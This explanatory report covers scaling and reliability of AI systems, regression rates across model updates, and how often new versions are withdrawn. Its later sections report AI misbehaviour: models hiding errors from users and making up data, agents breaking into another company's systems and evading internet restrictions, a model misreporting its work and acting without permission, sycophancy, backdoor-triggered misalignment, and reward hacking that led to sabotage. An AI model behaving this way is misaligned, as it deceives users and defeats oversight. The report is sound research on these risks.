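Here k is a constant and a is negative. As with text, a tenfold cut in F takes 10^(−1/a) times as many demonstrations. At a clearance of 10 mm, a was −0.72, so the cut takes 10^(1/0.72), or about 25, times as many. At 4 mm, a was −0.19, so it takes about 180,000 times as many.

| Clearance | Exponent a | Data to halve failures | Data to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 2.6× | 25× |
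| 7 mm | −0.58 | 3.3× | 53× |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 4.1× | 110× |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 7.2× | 720× |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 38× | 180,000× |

The bottom right figure is an extrapolation, and it is too uncertain to plan a project around. Training sets had sizes such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations, and each point on the curve came from a single training run in simulation. An exponent of −0.25 instead of −0.19 would reduce the multiplier from 180,000 to 10,000. Each reported success rate is an average of the three best evaluations during training, 300 attempts in all. A robot with 99.9% success would usually complete 300 attempts without a failure, so this is too few to confirm that the power law continues to that level. There is better support for the finding that the exponent changes with precision, because the other two tasks, stacking narrow blocks and rolling a ball to a target, showed the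 same pattern.

Xu and colleagues fitted a second formula for the number of demonstrations needed to reach a chosen success rate at clearance P:

ln N = m/(P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the chosen success rate. The constant c is the limit precision, and N grows without bound as P approaches it. For the basic peg-insertion system, c was 2.35 mm. Compared with a 10 mm clearance, reaching 50% success takes about 8 times as many demonstrations at 5 mm and about 60 times as many at 4 mm.

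Changing the system changed the limit, c. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose to 3.85 mm, which makes a 4 mm clearance almost unachievable. Clearer demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations came from a program that paused to realign the peg at the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The replacement program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the team kept only the successes. Those examples were easier to learn from because similar views were no longer paired with different movements.

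The benefit of more data also depended on model size. In the ball-rolling task, more demonstrations did not clearly help a small network, but a larger network's results followed the power law closely. A team whose robot fails at tight clearances may therefore gain more from adding a camera, better demonstrations or a larger network than from a hundred times more of the same data.

### The march of nines

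Karpathy's rule of thumb that every nine takes the same amount of work comes from his experience with self-driving cars. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the process a "march of nines" and estimated that the team had got through two or three nines in about five years. A near-perfect demonstration ride in an early Waymo car, around 2014, had made the problem look almost solved. According to Karpathy, the work left after such a demonstration is fixing the many kinds of behaviour that fail in real use.

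Under a power law, each additional nine of reliability multiplies the data needed by a constant. With the exponent for the 10 mm peg, one more nine takes 25 times the data, two take 600 times and three take about 15,000 times. Each nine would take the same amount of additional data only if failures fell exponentially, as F = F₀·10^(−N/N₁), where F₀ is the initial failure rate and N₁ is the data needed for one nine. None of the curves fitted in these studies has that shape.

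The two can be reconciled if work means time or effort and the supply of data keeps growing. Suppose a company's total driving data doubles every year. Each 25-fold increase then takes about 4.6 years, so each nine takes the same time even though it needs 25 times as much data as the last. But this is practical only if the exponent is reasonably steep. If each nine needed 180,000 times as much data, it would take more than 17 years.

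A team can also collect data specifically on failures. If a car fails once every 1,000 miles and the team needs 100 examples to remove 90% of failures, finding them takes 100,000 miles of driving. The car then fails once every 10,000 miles, so finding another 100 examples takes a million miles. The number of examples to study, label and train on stays the same, so each tenfold reduction in failures could feel like equal work to the engineers, even though the fleet drives ten times as far. It is unknown whether 100 examples would keep removing 90% of the remaining failures, and this becomes doubtful if those failures have increasingly varied causes.

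Patel suggested that newer systems might need less of this work, because general-purpose models already have the perception and common sense that self-driving teams spent years building. Karpathy was unconvinced and replied that such models still make many mistakes and have gaps to fill. The studies of larger models and new training methods partly support Patel's argument, since both can change how much a system improves from a given amount of data.

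### Collecting the rare cases

Random collection is inefficient because most driving is uneventful. *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out that each extra hour of fleet driving adds mostly common situations, so rare ones become increasingly expensive to collect.

Zheng and colleagues tested targeted data collection by keeping the training set at 2 million demonstrations and changing only how many came from two rare types of manoeuvre between main roads and side roads. Increasing the number of examples of one type from 4,972 to 21,836 reduced the open-loop error by 33%. For the other type, increasing the number from 643 to 2,569 reduced it by about a quarter.

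Under their general scaling law, which has an exponent of −0.188, reducing prediction error by 33% through random collection would take about 8 times as much data, or more than 14 million extra demonstrations. The targeted approach took about 17,000. This comparison assumes that the general law also holds for the rare manoeuvre, and lower prediction error may not lead to fewer failures.

Closed-loop tests support the same conclusion, but less clearly. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model on rare events such as work zones and unusual vehicles. The original model collided in 58.8% of cases. Further training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives reduced this to 11.1%, and adding data from rare events reduced it to zero. Random data produced most of the improvement, perhaps because the original model was poorly adapted to the test conditions. When the team added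 rare events from a second source, the collision rate rose to 5.6%, with all collisions at complex intersections, which the new data represented poorly. The last three rates match two, zero and one collisions in 18 cases, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. Starting from the same driving model, the researchers generated extra training data in several rounds. When they spread the data evenly over situations or chose it at random, the driving score levelled off at about 0.69. When they generated more data for situations in which the current model failed, and updated the list of those situations after each round, the score reached 0.751 after the same number of training steps. Using the first list throughout also helped, but less, because each new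 version of the model fails in different situations.

This approach still depends on finding the failures. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo's Critic searches more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving for poor behaviour and passes those cases to a simulator for further training. Few developers have comparable driving data. Simulation can turn one rare case into thousands of variations, but *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) says simulated data needs careful calibration to keep its behaviour close to that of real traffic. A simulator also cannot supply a kind of event that nobody has recorded or thought of.

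### Getting more from the same data

Developers can also change what a model learns from each recording. A planned path is only a few numbers, so it gives a large model little to learn from. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained driving models to predict camera images as well as the path.

In one version of the model, increasing the training data from 700,000 to 70 million frames reduced path error by only 4% when the model learned from paths alone, but by 34% when it also learned to predict images. With the largest dataset, image prediction reduced collisions by 20% in this version and by 16% in a second. At 700,000 frames, however, the second version had 11% more collisions with image prediction than without it. Even with image prediction, 100 times as much data reduced collisions by only 25% in the first version and 41% in the second, far short of the 90% reduction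 needed to add a nine of reliability.

Reinforcement learning in simulation addresses covariate shift more directly, because the model practises in the situations its own mistakes create. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared it with imitation learning on scenes without traffic lights or overpasses. The imitation model's closed-loop results levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The reinforcement-learning model used at most 10,000 scenes, yet it had much lower collision rates and covered 99% of the distance to its goals.

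Jeon and colleagues then used probes, simple classifiers that read information from inside a network, to test whether the models anticipated where other vehicles would go. In near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared too late to be useful. Training on more scenes made the models better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not at picking out the dangerous one in time. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside a model, its planned path often became safer. This suggests that training models to anticipate other vehicles in near-collisions could prevent failures that adding ordinary driving data would not.

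## How often does a change make a system worse?

Many changes don't work, even when they come from more data or a better training method. The share that fail, f in the formula for the release cycle, determines how many attempts each improvement takes. The best records of this share come from websites and other software products, because companies have tested many thousands of changes on real users.

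### Success rates of product experiments

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each user either the current version of a product or a changed one, and compares what the two groups do. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results. At a success rate of one in three, a team needs an average of three attempts for each improvement, and at 10% it needs ten.

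Experts often misjudge which ideas will work. Managers at Bing gave low priority to a new way of displaying advertising headlines, so it went untested for more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. Connecting Bing to social media cost more than $25 million and achieved almost nothing.

These rates are an imperfect guide to changes in AI training because they come from mature products, where the obvious improvements have already been made. The product changes are also mostly small and separate. According to Kohavi's 2016 slides, *Online Controlled Experiments*, Microsoft ran hundreds of experiments at once and found at most about two pairs a week that interfered with each other, usually because of a bug. AI training adjusts parameters that a model uses for many tasks, so a change meant to improve mathematics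 may also affect how the model writes letters.

AI developers also tend to release many changes together, and Kohavi's slides illustrate the risk. If we assume that each new feature has a 10% chance of a serious fault, a release that combines seven of them has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of containing at least one serious fault.

### Success rates in AI research

Most of the available counts for AI research itself come from experiments in which AI agents propose the changes. In March 2026, Karpathy had an agent adjust the training of a small language model for two days. The agent kept a change if the model's loss fell and otherwise undid it. Fortune (2026) reports that 20 of its 700 experiments, or about 3%, led to improvements. According to VentureBeat, the 20 changes together cut the training time of a larger model from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, so they can't all have been lucky.

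Other projects report much higher rates. *VACE* (2026) describes 44 attempts to improve an agent's harness, which is the software and instructions around its model. Of these, 25 improved the harness's performance, 17 worsened it and two left it unchanged. *Rehearse* (2026) analyses logs from AutoSOTA, another project in which agents propose modifications. In the first two rounds, 70% of modifications improved the result, but only 43% did from the sixth round onwards. The average gain from a successful modification fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

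The rates differ partly because some projects started from systems with more room for improvement than others. They also depend on measurement, because if scores vary randomly from run to run, a change that does nothing will score higher about half the time. A 43% success rate with an average gain of 0.3% may therefore include many changes that did nothing. All these projects were small, and there seems to be no comparable public count for the training of a leading model.

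### How useless changes get accepted

A team can reject most useless changes and still find that many of the changes it accepts are useless. Suppose it tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work. Its test has a power of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of real improvements, and 2.5% of useless ideas pass by chance. The team accepts 80 good ideas and 22.5 useless ones on average, so 22% of the accepted changes don't help. In general, if a share s of ideas work, the test has power w and a share a of useless ideas pass, the useless share of accepted changes is

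a(1 − s) / (a(1 − s) + ws).

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, apply this formula to success rates from several companies:

| Source of the success rate | Ideas that work | Useless share at 80% power | Useless share at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
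| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Power depends on the size of the test and of the improvement, so the right-hand column applies to a team that looks for small gains with a small test. Looking at many results without adjusting for their number also raises the share of errors. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) cites a study by Berman and Van den Bulte that found error shares of up to 25% in such cases.

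Many AI agents that modify themselves follow a much looser rule and keep any change that scores higher. If about half of useless changes pass under this rule, the team in the example would accept 450 useless changes and at most 100 good ones, so at least about 82% of the changes it accepts wouldn't help.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on agents that rewrote their own instructions. The agents used small models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and chose among changes by testing them on the same 40 problems each time. ZayxShawn then checked the accepted changes on 120 new problems. When the starting instructions contained one planted mistake, agents with the two larger models removed it but also accepted other changes. Of all the changes accepted, 30% to 42% didn't help. When no real improvement was available, agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these were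 useless or harmful. The weakest agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

The proposed remedy is a betting game. The current and changed versions try the same problems, and only problems that exactly one of them solves count. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 each time the changed version wins and by 0.5 each time it loses. The agent accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run that includes some losses. If the change doesn't help, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20.

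With this rule, the agents removed the planted mistake and accepted no other changes, using about 18% fewer evaluations. But when the planted mistake was milder, the agents gained 14 percentage points with the stricter rule and 18 with the loose one. The one-in-20 limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that tries hundreds of useless changes may still accept several of them.

Too strict a rule for accepting changes can waste most of the available progress. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compared eight acceptance rules over 30 runs each. A rule that took the best-scoring candidates gained 7.04 percentage points on average, while a strict rule based on the Bonferroni correction gained only 2.35. The correction divides the permitted error among all the tests. The paper's own method accepted few useless changes and gained 7.02 points, almost the same as taking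 the best-scoring candidates, so useless changes did little harm to the final average in this experiment.

Experiments that train a model have another source of noise, because the result depends on random choices such as the order of the examples. Researchers fix these choices with a number called a seed. In *SERA* (2026), a study of coding agents, one setting did better with two seeds, but another did better by 2.2% with a third. The paper advises scepticism about gains below 2% to 3% measured with only three seeds. Each extra seed takes another training run, which is practical for a small model but rarely for a large one.

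The agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) accept a gain immediately if it is more than twice the usual variation between runs, and repeat the experiment with a second seed if it is smaller. If the current best score is accurate and the second run only has to beat it again, a change with no effect still passes about a quarter of the time.

### Negative flips

A real improvement in average accuracy can hide many regressions. A negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of items the old version got right.

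Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 85% on a test of 1,000 items, while 5% of all items flip from right to wrong. The old version got 800 right. The new one gets 50 of those wrong but gains 100 others, for a total of 850. The negative flip rate is 50/800, or 6.25%. Although the total rose by 50, someone who relied on the old version would find that the new one fails on one in 16 of the items it got right.

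Some flips are only changes of luck. If a model guesses between k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, some of its correct answers are lucky guesses that the next version may miss. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the share of all items that flip this way as

(1 − a_old)(1 − a_new) / (k − 1),

where a_old and a_new are the accuracies of the two versions. If the 1,000 items have four options each, this gives 1%, so about 10 of the 50 lost answers were probably guesses. The formula assumes that the two versions guess independently of each other.

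### Studies of model updates

The clearest figures for real updates come from an August 2026 study, Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared five pairs of successive open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Accuracy averaged over the three subjects rose in every pair, by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, every new version also lost some of the old one's correct answers:

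| Update | Correct before | Of those, lost | Negative flip rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 125 | 15 | 12.0% | +1.2 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 86 | 17 | 19.8% | +6.1 points |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 43 | 10 | 23.3% | +13.0 points |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 115 | 12 | 10.4% | +6.1 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 67 | 17 | 25.4% | +18.3 points |

The gain of 1.2 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 is the difference between about 17 new successes and 15 new failures. Other tests gave lower and higher rates. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 failed only 2.6% of the problems its predecessor had solved. On a harder mathematics test, the newer Mistral model failed 248 of the 449 problems the older one had solved, or 55%, although its accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

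Lucky guesses can't explain many of the losses in programming, because a guessed program rarely works. They matter more on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which these models did little better than chance. Across the five pairs, the new versions lost 29% to 47% of the old ones' correct answers, but for every pair Harmon and colleagues' formula predicts at least as many losses from guessing alone.

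These are small models, and Sheng and Lu had them answer each question only once, without a separate reasoning stage. The results show that large losses can accompany a better average, but the rates may be quite different for today's leading models.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) includes newer commercial models. The researchers asked models to grade how well a text answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed, replaced each model with a newer version and counted the grades that had matched a human's but no longer did. With a simple prompt, these losses ranged from 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash to 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini.

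The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures fit only if the 28.0% is a share of all grades. Accuracy fell from about 58% to 37%. Losing 28% of the correct grades would have left accuracy at about 42%, even if the newer model corrected none of the older one's mistakes. The newer model therefore got nearly half of the older model's correct grades wrong. By the same calculation, the Gemini update lost about 5% of the earlier version's correct grades.

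The same update could help or hurt depending on the prompt. With a more complex prompt that scored each text against a list of questions, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini. Small updates generally caused more losses with this prompt than with the simple one, so a team can't rely on regression rates that someone else measured with a different prompt.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models against requirements instead of right answers. The researchers collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated some of the requirements and left out others. The researchers checked how often the answers met each requirement before and after updates to GPT-4o and to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They counted each combination of prompt, requirement and update as one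 case, and the newer model did worse in 22.9% of cases.

When the prompt didn't state a requirement, performance fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate when it did. One update of GPT-4o, from May to August 2024, made answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt hadn't asked for that. Developers are unlikely to notice such a change because they seldom test for requirements they left out of the prompt.

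### Why updates cause regressions

One cause is forgetting, which happens when training on new material changes parameters that a model's older abilities also depend on. Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in almost 30 combinations of model and further training, using 12 public tests and correcting for lucky guesses. Most of it was low to moderate, well below what many earlier experiments had found, and larger models forgot less. Training models to follow instructions hurt their performance most on questions about culture and general knowledge.

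A model can start failing a test question without losing the knowledge needed to answer it. After specialised training on code, a model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with a block of code, so that the test couldn't find its answer. Including examples in the prompt reduced the problem, which suggests that the model still had the knowledge but had become worse at using it.

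Answers that a model only just got right are especially easy to lose. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classification, explains this through the margin, the gap between a model's score for the right answer and its score for the next best. When the margin is narrow, a slight shift during training is enough to change the answer. Sheng and Lu's results support this for multiple-choice questions but not for programming. On a broad knowledge test, the old model was less confident about a lost answer than about a kept one in 74% to 84% of comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test, the figure was 44% to 64%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

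Updates also change what a model does when the instructions leave a choice open. Yu and colleagues examined regressions between versions of Gemini Flash by having the newest version compare the reasoning behind the old and new relevance grades. They checked 50 of its diagnoses themselves. With the complex prompt, the most common problem was that the newer model graded slightly relevant texts as completely irrelevant, which happened in 33% of cases. In another 18%, its reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted that reasoning. With the simple prompt, the newer model most often gave too much weight to a single detail.

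Competing objectives are a third cause. Developers want a model to be knowledgeable, follow instructions and give answers that people like, and training for one of these can weaken another. Harmon and colleagues cite earlier work in which training first on example answers and then on human preferences lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 2%. Requirements within a prompt can also compete. Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19% as they added more requirements to a prompt, so developers can't protect every behaviour just by listing them all in the prompt.

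### What reduces regressions

Developers can train a new model to preserve the old model's answers. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), an early method limits the negative flip rate and trains the new model to improve within that limit. In practice, developers penalize the new model when its outputs differ from the old model's. A heavy penalty also makes it harder for the new model to correct the old one's mistakes. Another method combines the outputs of several models, all of which must run for every request.

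Developers can also average the parameters of the old and new models. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites work in which averaging reduced negative flips while keeping some of the update's gains. Harmon and colleagues tested averaging and related ways of merging models, and found that these methods didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

Another approach is to train a model on its own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, instead of on answers written by people or other models. These outputs are already likely under the model's current parameters, so learning from them should change it less. Sheng and Lu cite two 2025 papers on this idea, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, which disagree about whether the amount of change in a model's outputs predicts forgetting well. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting after reinforcement learning and after training on example answers, but they compared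 finished models that differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

Developers who build on someone else's model can change only the prompt. Yang and colleagues' automatic methods for choosing and wording requirements improved performance by 4.8% on average. One of them also shortened prompts by 43% by leaving out requirements the model already met. The shorter prompt may be less safe in the long run, because performance is most likely to drop on unstated requirements after the next update.

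The last option is to keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. This repairs some negative flips but gives up some of the new model's successes. In the example with 50 lost and 100 gained answers, sending a random tenth of requests to the old model would repair five answers and spoil ten. The approach raises overall accuracy only if the team has a warning signal that flags more lost answers than gained ones.

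Sheng and Lu tried this by sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest to the old model. They judged risk by how differently the two models rated the same answer.

| Update and test | Lost answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 12 of 45 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 8 of 26 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 5 of 17 | +1.8 points |

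The gain in the last row is about three answers. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose in advance would probably do worse. The team would also have to keep both models running, which may still be worthwhile if the lost answers matter far more than the gained ones, for example if the old model reliably refuses to delete a customer's files and the new one sometimes doesn't.

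## How often is a new version critically broken?

A critical failure makes a new version unfit for release, while an ordinary regression usually leaves it usable. Developers find some critical failures during training, some in tests before release, and some only after people have started using the version. They publish so little about broken versions that the known cases are much better evidence of how versions break than of how often they do.

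### Faults found during training

The simplest training failure is a sudden jump in the loss. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) describes about 20 such jumps during the training of Google's 540-billion-parameter language model. Each time, the team restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. These jumps do little damage because developers watch the loss throughout training.

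Bad behaviour is harder to see, because a model can score well while concealing its mistakes. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes cases that arose mostly during development and testing. During its development, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself hidden notes to keep errors from users and, in some cases, to make up missing data. OpenAI still released the model in July 2026. A serious fault in training therefore doesn't always prevent a version's release, since the developer can train the model further.

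A version can also do harm before anyone releases it. In summer 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Martin, OpenAI learned of the break-in weeks later from Hugging Face. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after another agent got past its internet restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the new monitors flagged that incident within 15 minutes.

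### A version that failed its tests

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. News that it wouldn't came on 28 September, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. It was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

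Mint reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal there was a trade-off. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but one that keeps going may go beyond what the user allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", so the improvement and the critical fault may have had the same cause. The extra persistence would have counted as a gain in tests that measured only ability.

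Mint describes the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as scrapped, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the model as an example of the company holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra was scrapped or delayed hardly affects an estimate of the failure rate, because it was a finished candidate that didn't pass.

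### Versions withdrawn after release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a version that passed its tests but failed in use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered users, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

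The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding the model for good ratings probably made the problem worse.

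The update generally did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results. A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because flattery could raise the ratings the test measured.

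OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault lasting only a few days could still reach many of them. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

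Six weeks later OpenAI withdrew another version, an update meant to improve the length of answers from a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that automatic monitoring detected an increase in content flags less than a week after the release.

### Faults outside the model

A system can get worse even when its model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced poor answers from its model Claude in August and early September 2025 to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the faults.

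It happened again in 2026, in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to the product in March and April. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints varied too much to point to a single cause. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of one of the changes. To make sessions resume faster, the company had Claude Code delete the model's older reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn after that, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic released this change on 26 March and had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

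OpenAI made a similar mistake with a setting in January 2026, when it shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two levels and accidentally shortened it at a third. It restored the third level 25 days later. Neither company withdrew a model in any of these cases, so a count of withdrawn models misses all of them. Whether they were critical depends on the use. For example, a forgetful programming assistant is a nuisance if the user reads its code, but could be dangerous if they run it without checking.

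### How a small change can cause a large failure

A narrow change to a model can damage its behavior in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected open questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

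The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. The model apparently learned something more general from examples of the assistant deceiving the user than from examples of it helping with a legitimate request.

A further experiment shows how tests can miss misalignment. The researchers trained a model on flawed code when the request contained a certain phrase and on secure code when it didn't. With the phrase, about half of the model's answers to the selected questions were misaligned. Without it, fewer than 0.1% were. A tester who didn't know the phrase and asked 100 questions would have at least a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no misaligned answers.

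*Nature* published a later version of the research in January 2026, with rates of up to 50%. OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026) records the finding as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm but hadn't yet caused any.

Other researchers have found the effect with different data and models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it in models as small as half a billion parameters, using examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned. The damage can be easy to repair once it is found. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) restored a model's behaviour with a few hundred good examples.

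In all these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples on purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary development. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic really used. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unlike its training. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

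Something like this may already have happened outside an experiment. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who sees reason to believe that OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating. An automatic grader that doesn't detect cheating gives full marks, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. In one of the incidents, an agent took data from a government website without permission, and the automatic grader marked some of its responses as correct.

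These percentages describe how often a deliberately damaged model gives bad answers to questions chosen to reveal the damage, not the chance that a real update will go wrong. They do show that the size of a change, or the narrowness of its purpose, is a poor guide to how badly it can fail.

### An estimate from one developer's releases

Suppose a developer completes 40 versions and withdraws or shelves two of them. The observed rate is 5%, but with so few failures the true rate could be quite different. A 95% interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. Its lower end is the rate at which two or more failures in 40 would have a probability of only 2.5%, which is about 0.6%. Its upper end is the rate p at which two or fewer failures would be that unlikely:

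(1 − p)⁴⁰ + 40p(1 − p)³⁹ + 780p²(1 − p)³⁸ = 0.025

The three terms are the probabilities of no failures, one failure and two failures. The solution is about 17%.

OpenAI's release notes cover 34 new or updated text models from July 2024 to July 2026, not counting changes to voice, settings or instructions. OpenAI withdrew two of them, the GPT-4o update and the o4-mini update. Endoflife.date, a public list of software versions and how long developers support them, has 25 text models that OpenAI released to other developers between 11 December 2025 and 17 November 2026. OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn any of these over a fault. It did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes one shelved version out of 26.

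| Count | Versions | Withdrawn or shelved | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 40 | 2 | 5% | 0.6% to 17% |
| OpenAI, July 2024 to July 2026 | 34 | 2 | 5.9% | 0.7% to 20% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 to November 2026 | 26 | 1 | 3.8% | 0.1% to 20% |

A reasonable guess is that OpenAI withdraws or shelves about one version in 20, but the data would also fit one in 100 or nearly one in five. The two OpenAI counts overlap in time, so they don't independently confirm each other. The release notes also leave out some launches, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Adding these three would lower the first rate to 5.4%.

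The intervals are probably also too narrow. They are valid only if each version fails independently, but OpenAI often releases several related models on the same day, and these may share a fault. The 25 recent models came out on 16 days. If each of those days counts as one release and GPT-6.1 Astra as another, the rate is one in 17, and the upper end of the interval is 29%.

If 5% of new versions are critically broken, measuring that rate to within two percentage points either way would take about 460 independent versions, or 18 years at 25 versions a year. Training methods and safety standards will have changed many times by then, so results from the early versions would be little help in estimating the rate for later ones.

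### What the count leaves out

Developers rarely publish how many candidates they discard before release. Suppose a team builds 400 candidates, rejects 100 for critical faults and 260 for ordinary reasons, and releases 40, of which it later withdraws two. The withdrawal rate is 5%, but a quarter of all candidates were critically broken. In the formula for the release cycle, f is the share of candidates that are critically broken, so the withdrawal rate is not a substitute for f and may be far too low.

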